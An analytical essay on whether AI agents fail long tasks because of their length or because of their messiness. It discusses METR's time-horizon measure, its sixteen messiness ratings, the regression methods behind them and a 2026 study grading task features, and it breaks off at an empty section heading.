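# Do AI agents fail on long tasks because the tasks are long or because they are messy?

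## What task length and messiness mean, and how they could be confused

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task on its own by running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Researchers often describe how capable agents are by the length of the tasks they can finish, where length means the time a skilled person would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. The measure builds on a pattern in the paper's data: the longer a task takes people, the less often agents complete it. This pattern doesn't establish why agents fail, because a task that fills a working day also tends to have instructions that leave more open, and mistakes that take longer to show, than a one-minute task.

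Two jobs might each take a skilled programmer an hour. In the first, she writes a program that converts data files from one format to another. She has a page of instructions covering every rule, and tests she can run as often as she likes to find mistakes within seconds. In the second, a colleague asks her to find out why a weekly report "looks off". He hasn't told her what a correct report would look like, there are no tests, and she can judge her fix only by whether anyone later complains. Both jobs take a human the same time, so if an agent succeeds at the conversion and fails at the report, the difference can't be due to length. And if a set of tasks contained mostly conversions at one hour and mostly odd-looking reports at eight, success would fall as tasks got longer, whether or not length had any effect.

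### How METR times people and fits the curve

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, almost all from three sets. SWAA contains single-step actions that take a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. HCAST contains software tasks that take from a minute to about thirty hours, including a 56-minute data conversion much like the programmer's. RE-Bench contains machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the longer tasks. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and paid bonuses for success and speed.

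A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. If three people take 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the ordinary mean is 70, so one slow worker affects the geometric mean less. Kwa and colleagues left out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons that would not apply to a model, such as getting bored, not knowing a particular tool's quirks, or giving up early for better-paying work. They accept that this probably underestimates the length of the longest tasks. RE-Bench is an exception because everyone had a fixed eight hours, and researchers estimated the lengths of 21 HCAST tasks that had no usable timings.

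These lengths are rough. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that about 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's "true" length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Task length also depends on who does the work. Kwa and colleagues found that a maintainer of one of METR's code repositories took five minutes to fix a bug that took an outside contractor 81 minutes. On its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR recommends reading a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new hire or a freelancer who knows the trade but not the project.

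METR then scores each agent attempt as a success or a failure and fits a curve for each agent separately:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t*, and *h* and *β* are fitted parameters. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon, the human time at which the agent's fitted chance of success is one half. The slope *β* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. With logarithms to base 2, *β* is the drop in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures) each time the task doubles in length.

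Suppose an agent has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6, roughly the average that METR reports for its own tasks in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). A 15-minute task is two halvings below the horizon, so the log-odds of success are 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, which means odds of about 3.3 to 1, or a 77% chance. A four-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, so the log-odds are −1.2 and the chance is 23%. (With natural logarithms of task length, which METR also uses, the same slope is about 0.87.) Even though the second task is sixteen times as long, the agent would still fail about 23% of tasks like the first and complete about 23% of tasks like the second, so properties other than length could matter a good deal.

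This describes the task suite that METR used until autumn 2026. In November 2026 METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

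### Other things that length could mean

In a note on the limitations of the 50% time horizon, Thomas Kwa describes it as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace half the time (METR, 2026). A two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

One could instead count the steps in the agent's own run, its calls to outside tools, the tokens (word fragments) it reads and writes, or the minutes it takes. These counts can differ, and a run with many steps may have few that matter. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague where some code was. It took 98 actions over 22 minutes, most of them spent waiting for a reply. Only two of those actions, renaming an account and sending a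 message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent.

Wang and colleagues also separate the length a task requires from the length a run reaches. A task that needs twenty operations can turn into a run of eighty if the agent keeps failing and retrying. Plotting success against the number of steps taken will therefore show failures among the long runs, partly because failing made them long. The bias can also go the other way, since an agent that gives up after three steps leaves a short failed run. Human time avoids this bias because METR bases it on people's attempts, so the agent's behavior can't change it.

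A task's length is also different from the amount of material in it. A person with a video player can often answer a question about an hour-long film in a couple of minutes by skipping to the right scene. METR counts a thousand unrelated one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier repairs can understand.

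That definition selects long tasks whose parts depend on each other, and this dependence may itself make a task harder.

### Three explanations of the decline

The simplest explanation for why agents fail on long tasks is that longer tasks offer more chances to fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argues that long tasks contain more subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. On this account, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. This assumes that agents don't correct their mistakes. If they noticed their errors and fixed them easily, longer tasks would take more time but would be only slightly more likely to fail.

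Another explanation is that agents fail because tasks are messy. Kwa and colleagues use "messiness" to mean the untidy features of real work that benchmarks tend to lack, and they list several that are mostly missing from their own suite. Every task is scored automatically, and no other agents compete or need coordinating. Few tasks penalize a single mistake, and the environment mostly doesn't change while the agent thinks. To measure messiness, they rate tasks yes or no on sixteen such features and add up the ratings. If longer tasks are messier on average, and messiness is what makes agents fail, then messiness is a confounder, meaning a property that is associated with length and itself affects success, so its effect can be mistaken for an effect of length.

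An agent's success rate can fall as tasks get longer even if length itself has no effect. Suppose an agent completes 80% of clean tasks and 30% of messy ones, whatever their length, and that 80% of the one-hour tasks in a suite are clean but only 20% of the eight-hour tasks are. The agent will then succeed on 70% of the one-hour tasks and 40% of the eight-hour tasks, entirely because more of the longer tasks are messy. METR's note on modelling assumptions describes a version of this problem. It says that tasks vary in topic and messiness as well as length, and that the types that happen to be common at a given length influence the result a lot.

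On the remaining explanation, the time a task takes people stands in for its difficulty, which researchers cannot measure directly. Kwa and colleagues call completion time "a proxy for difficulty". Some tasks take people a long time because they require an insight or rare knowledge, and that may also be what stops the agent. In episode 47 of the podcast AXRP, David Rein, one of Kwa's co-authors, described the task of finding two inputs that a modified version of MD5, an old hashing algorithm, maps to the same output. Solving it requires knowing which existing attack fits and how to adapt it, and Rein thought the task depended more on expertise than on a long series of actions. METR similarly suspects that the hard questions in LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, are harder "in ways other than simply being longer".

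Human time can also be a poor proxy for difficulty. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, compared multiplying 67 by 34 on paper with solving a simple differential equation. The two take about the same time for people who can do them, but most would call the equation harder. Rein replied that METR wants to factor out expertise to get closer to something like the number of actions a task requires. That seems reasonable, though the MD5 example suggests that METR hasn't fully factored it out. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimates difficulty from AI results instead of assuming that it rises linearly with the logarithm of human time.

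In their pure forms, the explanations imply different results. The table shows what should happen under each if someone lengthens a task and changes nothing else, makes a task messier without changing how long it takes people, or puts both length and messiness into one regression.

| Explanation | Longer task, otherwise the same | Messier task, same human time | Length and messiness in one regression |
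|---|---|---|---|
| More length gives more chances to fail | Success falls | Little change | Length still predicts failure; messiness adds little |
| Messiness rises with length and causes the failures | Little change | Success falls | Messiness predicts failure; the effect of length shrinks towards zero |
| Human time stands in for difficulty | Little change, provided the added work is no harder than the rest | Success falls only if the mess makes the task harder for the agent | Length still predicts failure, because it carries the difficulty that messiness ratings leave out |

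The top and bottom rows match in the last column. A regression on length and messiness can provide evidence against the messiness explanation, but it cannot separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, however many tasks it includes. To separate the two, researchers have to lengthen a task.

The pure forms of these explanations are also too simple. A vague specification can make a task difficult, so messiness and difficulty overlap. Ord allows that some tasks may be harder than others per minute of human time, in which case accumulation and difficulty could both contribute to the decline. The useful question is how much of the decline each factor accounts for, and the answer could differ between kinds of work.

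### Prediction, causation and how to separate the factors

"Length predicts success after adjustment" means that among tasks with the same messiness, agents succeed less often on the longer ones. "Length causes failure" means that adding more of the same work to a given task would make the agent fail more often. METR's time horizon requires only that length predict success. METR writes that the method is sound if human time strongly predicts how hard a task is for AI systems. That is enough to forecast success on new tasks from a similar mix, but not when the mix changes or when someone wants to act on the result. For example, a manager who breaks a day's work into eight pieces, and checks each before the next begins, is assuming that length causes failure. If the agent was failing because nobody had decided what the work was for, the eight pieces will be vague too, and her time would have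 been better spent on the specification.

Statistical adjustment is the cheapest way to pull the factors apart. In its simplest form it adds a term to METR's curve:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\,\log_2 t - c\,m$$

where *m* is a messiness score, *b* the drop in log-odds per doubling of length at equal messiness, and *c* the drop per point of messiness at equal length. Everything then depends on how well *t* and *m* measure what they are supposed to measure. Rein pointed out that people disagree about what counts as messy, and that a colleague of his would call none of METR's tasks messy, since a program scores them all. If the ratings catch only part of the messiness, the rest can hide in *b* and make length look worse than it is. Errors in human time push the other way: a noisy length loses some of its predictive power, and a messiness score that goes along with true length can pick it up.

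Even with better measurement, the same regression results could fit two different explanations. Messiness could cause length, as when an unclear request adds an hour because people have to work out what the client wants. In that case, it is right to adjust for messiness when estimating the effect of length. But length could also cause messiness, since a project that runs for weeks may gather loose ends and half-made decisions along the way. Messiness is then one of the ways length causes failure, and adjusting for it removes part of the effect being measured.

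Researchers can also compare tasks within groups of similar tasks. In the invented example above, the success rate on clean tasks alone is 80% at both one hour and eight, so the apparent effect of length disappears. METR already sorts its tasks into families of similar ones, which could serve as groups. One family involves making crosswords of different sizes, so a 3-by-3 and a 5-by-5 grid differ in length but require the same kind of work. However, a larger grid has more words crossing one another, which may make each word harder to place. Narrow groups also contain few tasks, often of similar length, and a flat line through four points is weak evidence that length has no effect.

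The most direct method is to alter one task. An experimenter can delete the test suite, remove a paragraph from the instructions or add more of the same work, and then run the same agent on both versions. Comparing two versions of one task avoids the differences between unrelated tasks. However, it is hard to change only one property at a time. Without the tests, people may need two hours for what used to take one. The agent in the worked example succeeds on 50% of tasks of one length and 35% of tasks twice as long. Unless the experimenter times people again on the altered version, they can't tell whether a drop of that size comes from the missing tests or would have appeared on any task that takes people an hour longer.

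## METR's sixteen messiness ratings, 2025

Rating existing tasks for messiness takes less work than altering them, and METR took this approach in the paper that introduced the time horizon. Kwa and colleagues had read transcripts of agents' runs and noticed two common weaknesses. Agents had trouble judging whether a solution was right unless they had a unit test or another easy way to check it, and they seldom looked for information until something went wrong. On one task, they had documentation for a programming interface but typically guessed how it worked and opened the documentation only after an error. Two of the hardest tasks for their length, "blackbox" and "symbolic regression", required agents to guess a hidden function that they couldn't query freely.

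These transcripts couldn't show how much messiness matters, or whether agents failed the messy tasks because those tasks were also long. To measure messiness, two contractors and a researcher at METR rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on sixteen properties. Kwa and colleagues chose properties they expected to make real work harder than their own tasks, and to affect how well agents do. The messiness score can range from 0 to 16. The paper doesn't report how often the raters agreed.

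### What the raters looked for

The properties fall roughly into four groups, although the paper lists them without any grouping.

| Group | Property | A task has it if... |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what counts as success | Not purely automatic scoring | a person has to judge part of the result, or the instructions contain a rule that no program checks |
| | Implicit generalizability | a solution could meet the stated conditions and still be useless for the evident purpose, and the scoring checks for this |
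| | Non-explicit scoring | the instructions leave out some of what the score depends on, which makes the best course of action uncertain |
| | No provided verification | the agent has no ready-made way to check its answer during the run |
| Cost of mistakes | Limited resource | success depends on rationing something that the agent can't replenish, such as a fixed number of queries |
| | Not easily resettable | the agent can't readily return to the starting state, even if it has done nothing obviously foolish |
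| | Irreversible mistakes | a weaker human worker would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering their score in the first half of their time |
| | Exploited weaknesses | an opposing agent or program takes advantage of poor play |
| Surroundings | Dynamic environment | things that matter change even if the agent does nothing |
| | Difficult counterfactuals | the agent can't easily tell whether its own action caused an effect |
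| | Real-time coordination | the agent has to work with others, or run several processes at once |
| The work itself | Real-life source | it comes from a real problem or represents a whole piece of real work, and nobody has deliberately simplified it |
| | Information seeking | the agent has to find out things it couldn't have known in advance |
| | Novel situation | an unusual constraint or feature causes much of the difficulty |
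| | Self-modification | the agent has to change part of itself or build itself a new tool |
| | Self-improvement | the agent has to make itself permanently better at a wide range of tasks |

The definitions include examples for the less obvious properties. The example for implicit generalizability is a task to train a good small language model, with a target for its measured error. A model that takes a minute to produce each word fragment could meet the target and still be useless. In the example for difficult counterfactuals, the agent is speeding up a distributed computing system that occasionally slows down for reasons not given in the agent's instructions. A slowdown after one of the agent's changes could be due to the change, a heavier load or chance. A question about the number of days in March 2022 doesn't count as having non-explicit scoring, even if the instructions don't explain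 how it is scored, because the agent still knows what to do.

The properties overlap and differ in importance, but adding up the ratings treats them as separate and equally important. Suppose a task allows ten queries to a checking program. The queries are a limited resource, the agent can't reset the task once it has used them, and wasting them may be an irreversible mistake, so one feature of the task could add three points. Other properties could hardly vary in this suite. Programs score all of METR's tasks, so the property about automatic scoring could rarely apply. METR tried human judgement separately, on a few of its own code changes.

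Some definitions also overlap with length. A task gets the point for a real-life source only if nobody has cut it down to a smaller piece, which favors long tasks. Raters judge irreversible mistakes by what could go wrong in the first half of the time a person would spend on the task, so an eight-hour task allows four hours for such a mistake. The definition of a novel situation overlaps with difficulty instead, because the unusual feature must be a major reason that the task is hard. It would therefore be surprising if agents didn't do worse on tasks that get this point.

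### How much messiness adds to length

The mean score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that "write a good research paper" would score higher than any of these tasks, between 9 and 15 depending on the specifics.

To test whether messiness matters beyond length, Kwa and colleagues use the fitted curves to predict success on each task from its length alone. They subtract this prediction from the observed success rate to get the task's excess success rate. If the curves predict 60% for a task and agents complete it 35% of the time, its excess is −25 percentage points. Across the HCAST tasks, excess success falls by about 8.1 percentage points for each additional point of messiness. Agents would therefore be expected to have a success rate about 24 points lower on an hour-long task with a messiness score of 5 than on one with a score of 2. The R² is 0.251, so messiness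 accounts for about a quarter of the variation in success that length doesn't explain.

In the paper's plot of average success against human time, success falls by about 7 percentage points each time the human time doubles. So one additional messiness point lowers agents' success by about as much as doubling the length of the task, at least when any effect the two share is attributed to length.

The text gives no error bar for the 8.1 points, but the other figures allow a rough estimate. If the regression used all 97 HCAST tasks and they were independent, the 95% range would be about 5 to 11 points. But the tasks come in 46 families, and if each family gave only as much information as one task, the range would widen to about 4 to 12 points, still well above zero.

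Extending the line to much messier work would be a mistake. A research paper scoring 12 is almost nine points above METR's mean of 3.2, which would lower success by about 71 percentage points. An agent that completed half of METR tasks of average messiness would then have a predicted success rate of about −21% on such papers, which is impossible. Kwa and colleagues call the straight line an approximation, meant to give an intuitive idea of the size of the effect.

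METR also found that messier tasks tend to take people longer. Agents tend to fail on tasks that are both long and messy and to succeed on those that are short and clean. This pattern would appear if messiness were a confounder, but also if length alone caused the failures and messiness were only correlated with it. Short messy tasks and long clean ones would help separate these explanations, but very few short tasks in the suite have high messiness scores. The paper plots length against messiness but doesn't give a correlation coefficient.

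Another result in the paper also shows that a task's measured length doesn't fully account for its difficulty. Kwa and colleagues correlated the success of each pair of models across the same tasks. The average correlation was 0.71 for raw success rates and 0.38 for excess success rates. If only length made tasks hard for AI, the second number should be near zero, because a task on which one model did better than predicted would be no easier than usual for the others. Messiness could explain part of the remaining correlation, but so could errors in the human times. If METR happened to time slow workers on a task, its length would be overstated and every model would tend to beat the prediction.

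For the 0.38 correlation, Kwa and colleagues also define excess success differently than for the messiness result. They subtract the predicted success rate from the observed rate, then divide by the predicted rate. An agent that succeeds 12% of the time against a predicted 2% gets an excess of 5, while one that succeeds 90% of the time against a predicted 80% gets 0.125, although both are ten percentage points above the prediction. Tasks that a model was expected to fail, which are mostly the long ones, therefore have much more influence on this correlation.

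### The same improvement from a lower starting point

Kwa and colleagues mainly wanted to know how fast agents improve, so they also grouped the tasks by length and messiness and tracked each group's success rate over time. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and cleaner groups. They found no evidence that progress on messier tasks had plateaued or was much slower. For comparison, average success on all HCAST tasks rose from 23% for the March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 to 65% for its o3, which METR measured in April 2025.

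Equal improvement doesn't mean equal performance. Suppose success on clean tasks rises from 30% to 70%, and success on messy tasks from 10% to 50%. Both have risen by 40 points, but agents still fail half the messy tasks and only 30% of the clean ones. The messiness gap is 20 points at the start and 20 points at the end. (Whether the two trends are the same even depends on the scale. In log-odds, which METR's curves use, the messy tasks in this example improved more, by 2.2 against 1.7.)

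The trend mattered more to METR because its forecasts depend on it. Kwa and colleagues give the example of o1, an earlier OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes. If horizons double every 218 days, agents would reach a one-month horizon about 4.8 years after o1's release. If horizons on real work were half as long but doubled at the same rate, this would be delayed by 0.6 years, whereas if doubling took twice as long, the delay would be 4.8 years.

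For someone deciding whether to give an agent a job today, the current level of performance matters more than the trend. If one point of messiness has the same effect as doubling a task's length, agents' horizons would be about one-eighth as long on tasks three points messier. At the pace Kwa and colleagues measured for 2019 to 2025, one doubling every seven months, agents would reach any given horizon on those tasks almost two years later. That gap could exist even if horizons were growing at the same rate on both kinds of task.

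Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in METR's plot completed more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks. It argues that this should have been the headline result because METR itself describes messy tasks as closer to real work. That is a fair objection to quoting a time horizon as though it applied to any job, but the 30% figure is weaker evidence about why agents fail. The messiest half also contains longer tasks on average, so some of the low success could be due to length. Comparing only tasks shorter than an hour reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since the few messy tasks in that group may well be closer to an hour than to a minute.

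### Why the regression can't test length

The 8.1-point result shows that messiness predicts failure among tasks of the same length. It doesn't show whether length predicts failure among equally messy tasks, which would count against the messiness explanation. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's summary of the paper, suggests that agents struggle to carry out long sequences of actions more than they lack the skills for single steps. The messiness analysis doesn't test this length explanation because of the order in which METR analyzed the two variables.

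The analysis first fits success to task length, then fits the remainder to messiness. It therefore attributes to length any part of the decline that length and messiness could explain equally well. A joint regression would estimate both effects together and would not give length this priority.

If all the relationships are straight lines, one can work out how much the two-step method understates messiness. Let *y* be the success rate, *x* the logarithm of human time to base 2 and *m* the messiness score, each measured from its average. Suppose that success really follows

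$$y = -b\,x - c\,m + e$$

where *b* is the loss per doubling at equal messiness, *c* the loss per messiness point at equal length, and *e* is noise unrelated to either. Longer tasks are messier, so let *d* be the average rise in messiness for each doubling of length, which equals Cov(*x*, *m*)/Var(*x*). The first step fits *y* to *x* alone and finds a slope of −(*b* + *cd*). Length gets its own effect plus that of the messiness that comes with it. What remains after this step is

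$$u = -c\,(m - d\,x) + e$$

The term in brackets is the messiness that a task has beyond what is usual for its length. The second step should compare *u* with this extra messiness, but it compares *u* with the whole score *m*. The slope it finds is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(u,m)}{\mathrm{Var}(m)} = -c\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,m)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(x)\,\mathrm{Var}(m)}\right) = -c\,(1-r^2)$$

where *r* is the correlation between length and messiness. If the two were unrelated, the method would find the right answer. Otherwise, it shrinks the effect of messiness by a factor of 1 − *r*². With an assumed correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.75, and the effect in a joint regression would be 8.1/0.75 = 10.8 points. With a correlation of 0.3 it would be 8.9 points, and with 0.7 it would be 15.9.

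The effect of length is even less certain. If the paper's 7 points per doubling is the slope from the first step, then *b* + *cd* = 7. If the correlation is 0.5 and messiness rises by a third of a point per doubling, messiness accounts for 10.8 × ⅓ = 3.6 of the 7 points. That leaves 3.4 for length, about half of its apparent effect. If the correlation is instead 0.7 and messiness rises by 0.44 points per doubling, or about four points between a one-minute task and an eight-hour one, messiness accounts for 15.9 × 0.44 = 7 points, which leaves nothing for length. METR's method would report the same 8.1 points in both cases. Neither set of numbers is far-fetched for a scale on which tasks score between 0 and 8, so the published result is compatible with length having a substantial effect or none at all.

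The formula only approximates METR's first step, which uses each model's logistic curve. The curve levels off near 0% and 100%, so if it predicts 3% success on an eight-hour task, the excess can't fall below −3 points, however messy the task is. Because messy tasks are often long, this probably hides some more of the effect of messiness. METR also fits the curves to all of its tasks but runs the messiness regression only on HCAST, and Kwa and colleagues note that success drops abruptly between the SWAA tasks, which take under a minute, and the longer HCAST tasks. Nguyen and Fithian have since found, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. If a curve has the wrong shape, its errors carry over into the excess success rates, where the second step can mistake them for an effect of messiness or miss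 a real effect because of them.

A joint regression would avoid the problem of order, and it would be easy to run. It would need only each task's messiness score and METR's data, which *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says are public for both the original suite and a larger one from January 2026. Yet neither METR nor anyone using its data appears to have published such a regression. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) mentions models in which a task's difficulty for AI can differ from its human time, but its author hadn't explored them thoroughly enough to present them. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a later analysis that grades the tasks on about 25 new features, again compares those features with what length leaves unexplained.

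### Properties chosen with the models of 2025 in mind

Kwa and colleagues chose to rate properties that seemed relevant to how models perform, and they expected every one of them to make tasks harder. They warn that the properties are therefore "at least somewhat adversarially selected against current models", and that the relation they found between messiness and failure is probably too strong.

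Even if the raters judged each task fairly, the messiness score may partly reflect where the models of early 2025 were weak. For example, the team saw agents fail at symbolic-regression tasks, which involve guessing a hidden function from a limited number of queries. The messiness properties include limited queries and the need to probe an unfamiliar system, so such a task can earn points for the features that had already caused agents to fail. METR wrote the SWAA tasks without looking at any AI results, but the paper describes no such precaution for the messiness ratings.

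This selection inflates the estimated effect of messiness, while the two-step regression reduces it. Nobody has measured either bias, so it isn't clear whether 8.1 points is too high or too low.

Kwa and colleagues also expected corrections based on messiness to work less well for models released long before or after their analysis. METR later reported a result that fits this expectation. On a public task from the symbolic-regression family, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 never succeeded, while its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 83% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Neither the task's human time nor anything the raters would have scored changed between the two models. A single task can't establish a pattern, but this result is a reason not to apply the 8.1 points to models released in 2026. Messiness can also affect people and agents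 differently. When METR scrambled the file names in one task, people took longer and o1 did better.

### Too few tasks of one to four hours

Separating length from messiness requires tasks of similar length that differ in messiness, but the original suite had few tasks at the lengths that mattered most. Only 14 of its 170 tasks took people between one and four hours, and only about six took more than two. The best models of early 2025 had horizons in or near that range (o3's was about 110 minutes), so a few tasks largely determined the length at which these models appeared to stop succeeding.

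Those tasks were not a varied sample either. HCAST's tasks of around that length are mostly machine-learning engineering and security puzzles, in which the agent must break into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed roughly 60% of the tasks of one to two hours and none of those of two to four hours, but Kwa and colleagues report that it completed some tasks of more than four hours. Length alone can't easily explain a success rate that falls to zero and then recovers. A model that was poor at security puzzles would produce this pattern, and with about six tasks, bad luck might too. The messiness ratings don't help much in choosing between these explanations, because puzzles of one kind are likely to share many properties.

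METR has since enlarged the suite to about 230 tasks, but results for the best models still depend on a few of them. When METR removed the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%. Opus 4.6's drop came mainly from its high scores on RE-Bench, which has only five tasks in the enlarged suite. If removing a few tasks can shorten a horizon by 40%, dividing the long tasks by messiness will leave groups too small to be informative.

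On its page of current time horizons, METR still reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and it calls its own tasks "much 'cleaner'" than real economically valuable work. In METR's January 2026 note on limitations, Thomas Kwa lists messiness among the ways the benchmark differs from the real world, along with poorly defined goals and the background knowledge that employees have and contractors lack. He also says that METR mostly builds tasks that models can't yet do but may be able to do in a year or two. This could make length appear to matter less than it does, because if short tasks are included only when current models fail them, they will be harder than ordinary short tasks.

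Kwa says the team did only the work needed to establish a robust result, because building tasks and timing people were very expensive. He still stands by the long-run trend, but says the data are insufficient for some secondary analyses and some analyses of task subsets. By then the lack of tasks longer than two hours was becoming a problem, and the lengths of most of the longer tasks in the suite were estimated rather than measured by timing people.

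## A 2026 test of two dozen task features on METR's tasks

By early 2026, agents were much better at some kinds of task than at others that take people just as long. Researchers call this unevenness the "capabilities spike". *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* (2026) looked for its cause in METR's tasks, using task data and software from METR. It used an AI model to grade the tasks on about 25 features, then checked whether any feature predicted which tasks agents find easier or harder than their length suggests. Hardly any did, although METR's messiness score had predicted this a year earlier.

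### Greenblatt's claim about cheap checking

The study tested several explanations of the spike. Ryan Greenblatt proposed one of them in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), published by Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. He argues that agents do best on software engineering (SWE) tasks that need few new ideas and whose results are easy and cheap to check. He guessed that in March 2026 the 50% time horizon on such tasks was somewhere between a month and several years, if the agent could spend about what a person would cost. That is roughly 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, whereas he had expected about four times.

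An agent that can easily check its work can write tests, run them, fix what fails and repeat. A bad decision then wastes some time but seldom ruins the whole task. Easy checking also helps in training, because AI companies can automatically reward a model for correct results. Greenblatt suspects that agents are hurt more by being unable to check their own work than by the company being unable to check it in training. If he is right, errors need not accumulate over a long task, provided that the agent can detect them.

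Greenblatt's evidence comes largely from his own trials. He gave agents two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years, and he judged that they completed 3 to 12 months' worth of the work, with poor code quality. On an AI research task that was also easy to check, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, mostly because they were bad at finding and choosing ideas. The contrast fits his claim, but the research task involved improving something people had already heavily optimized, so it may just have been harder. He keeps the exact tasks private, and nobody timed people on them.

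In the LessWrong discussion of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, one commenter questioned whether these tasks are long in the relevant sense. Someone rebuilding a program from a reference version can pick one failing test, see how the original behaves, and fix that one thing. A large team could finish the project this way even if nobody worked on it for more than a few days, so the commenter thought the real horizon might be a few days or a week. Greenblatt broadly agreed, but replied that agents able to do a week's work at a time could still achieve a lot if they were cheap enough to use in large numbers.

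Another commenter pointed out that Greenblatt's forecasts don't fit a constant failure rate per hour of work. At a constant rate, an agent's 50% horizon should be ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6 times its 90% horizon, but for the end of 2026 Greenblatt expected a 50% horizon of years to decades and a 90% horizon of only hours or days. The commenter suggested that a few of the tasks contain a part that requires ideas or taste the agent lacks, and Greenblatt said this was his view too. If so, whether an agent completes a very long task depends mainly on whether the task has such a part.

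### How GPT-5.4 graded the tasks

GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, graded each HCAST and RE-Bench task from inside the task's environment, with the same tools an agent would have. It explored the files and read any scoring code, but did not solve the task. For each feature, it gave a reason for its grade and said how confident it was. The test left out SWAA, METR's set of tasks that take a few seconds, because recent models solve them easily.

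Twenty of the features are separate yes-or-no judgements and six are combinations of these. Some resemble the properties METR's raters used in 2025, but the two lists differ a good deal.

| Subject | METR's raters, 2025 | GPT-5.4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the answer | One property: the agent has no ready-made way to check | Five features, such as whether the agent can see its exact score, or a good substitute, cheaply and without limit |
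| Mistakes | Four properties, including limited resources and irreversible mistakes | One feature: the agent can recover easily from any state it reaches |
| New ideas | One property: something unusual causes much of the difficulty | Several features, such as whether known approaches suffice and whether the task resembles training data |
| Unclear instructions | One property: the instructions omit some of what the score depends on | No feature |
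| Changing surroundings, other agents | Separate properties for each | No feature |
| Dividing the work | No property | Three features, such as whether the longest subtask would take an expert under 5% of the total time |

To test Greenblatt's claim, the author defined a combined feature called ENI. A task has ENI if the agent can easily check its score, or at least a good substitute for it, and if every idea the task requires is on the internet or in the materials provided. A stricter version, ESNI, also requires the task to be more or less pure software engineering. Another combined feature, SSKB, applies if the agent can keep improving a solution in small steps using known approaches, or if the task is straightforward enough not to require this.

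These definitions only approximate what Greenblatt meant. He describes ideation as a matter of degree and says that almost every task needs some. ENI rules out only tasks that need a new idea, and few tasks that a METR contractor can finish in a day are likely to need one. Greenblatt's claim also concerns projects that last months or years, which give an agent time for thousands of rounds of testing. METR's tasks are far shorter. He also says that basic scaffolds (the software that runs a model as an agent) are not enough to get the performance he describes.

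### Small effects and wide intervals

The outcome was again the excess success rate (a task's success rate minus the rate predicted from its length), averaged over Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

The author then compared each feature with this outcome in three ways: by correlation, by the difference in average outcome between tasks with and without the feature, and by how well the feature predicts whether agents did better or worse than predicted. The last comparison leaves out tasks where the prediction was nearly right.

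Testing 25 useless features at the usual 5% threshold should make about one look significant by chance. To guard against this, the author registered three features in advance as the most promising, including ENI and SSKB, and a wider set as interesting to test. The author also applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 25 features the threshold becomes 0.2%, so an effect has to be about 2.9 standard errors from zero to count as significant, compared with 1.6 for a single test.

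All three favored features had small effects with wide confidence intervals, and one of them pointed in the wrong direction. In the wider set, only one feature, "only known approaches", was significant in the expected direction. A task has this feature if an agent can solve it by trying and combining methods it already knows. The effect was barely significant, and on only one of the three measures. This is weak evidence, since the correction accounts for the number of features but not for the three measures. The author considers the correction harsh because the features overlap, but few features were significant without it, and some of those pointed in the wrong direction.

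The author still believes that agents' abilities are uneven across tasks, but concluded that simple, objectively measurable task properties don't easily describe the unevenness. Their best guess from reading transcripts is that agents do well when a task is similar to what they were trained on, or when they can improve a solution in small steps.

### How large an effect could the study have missed?

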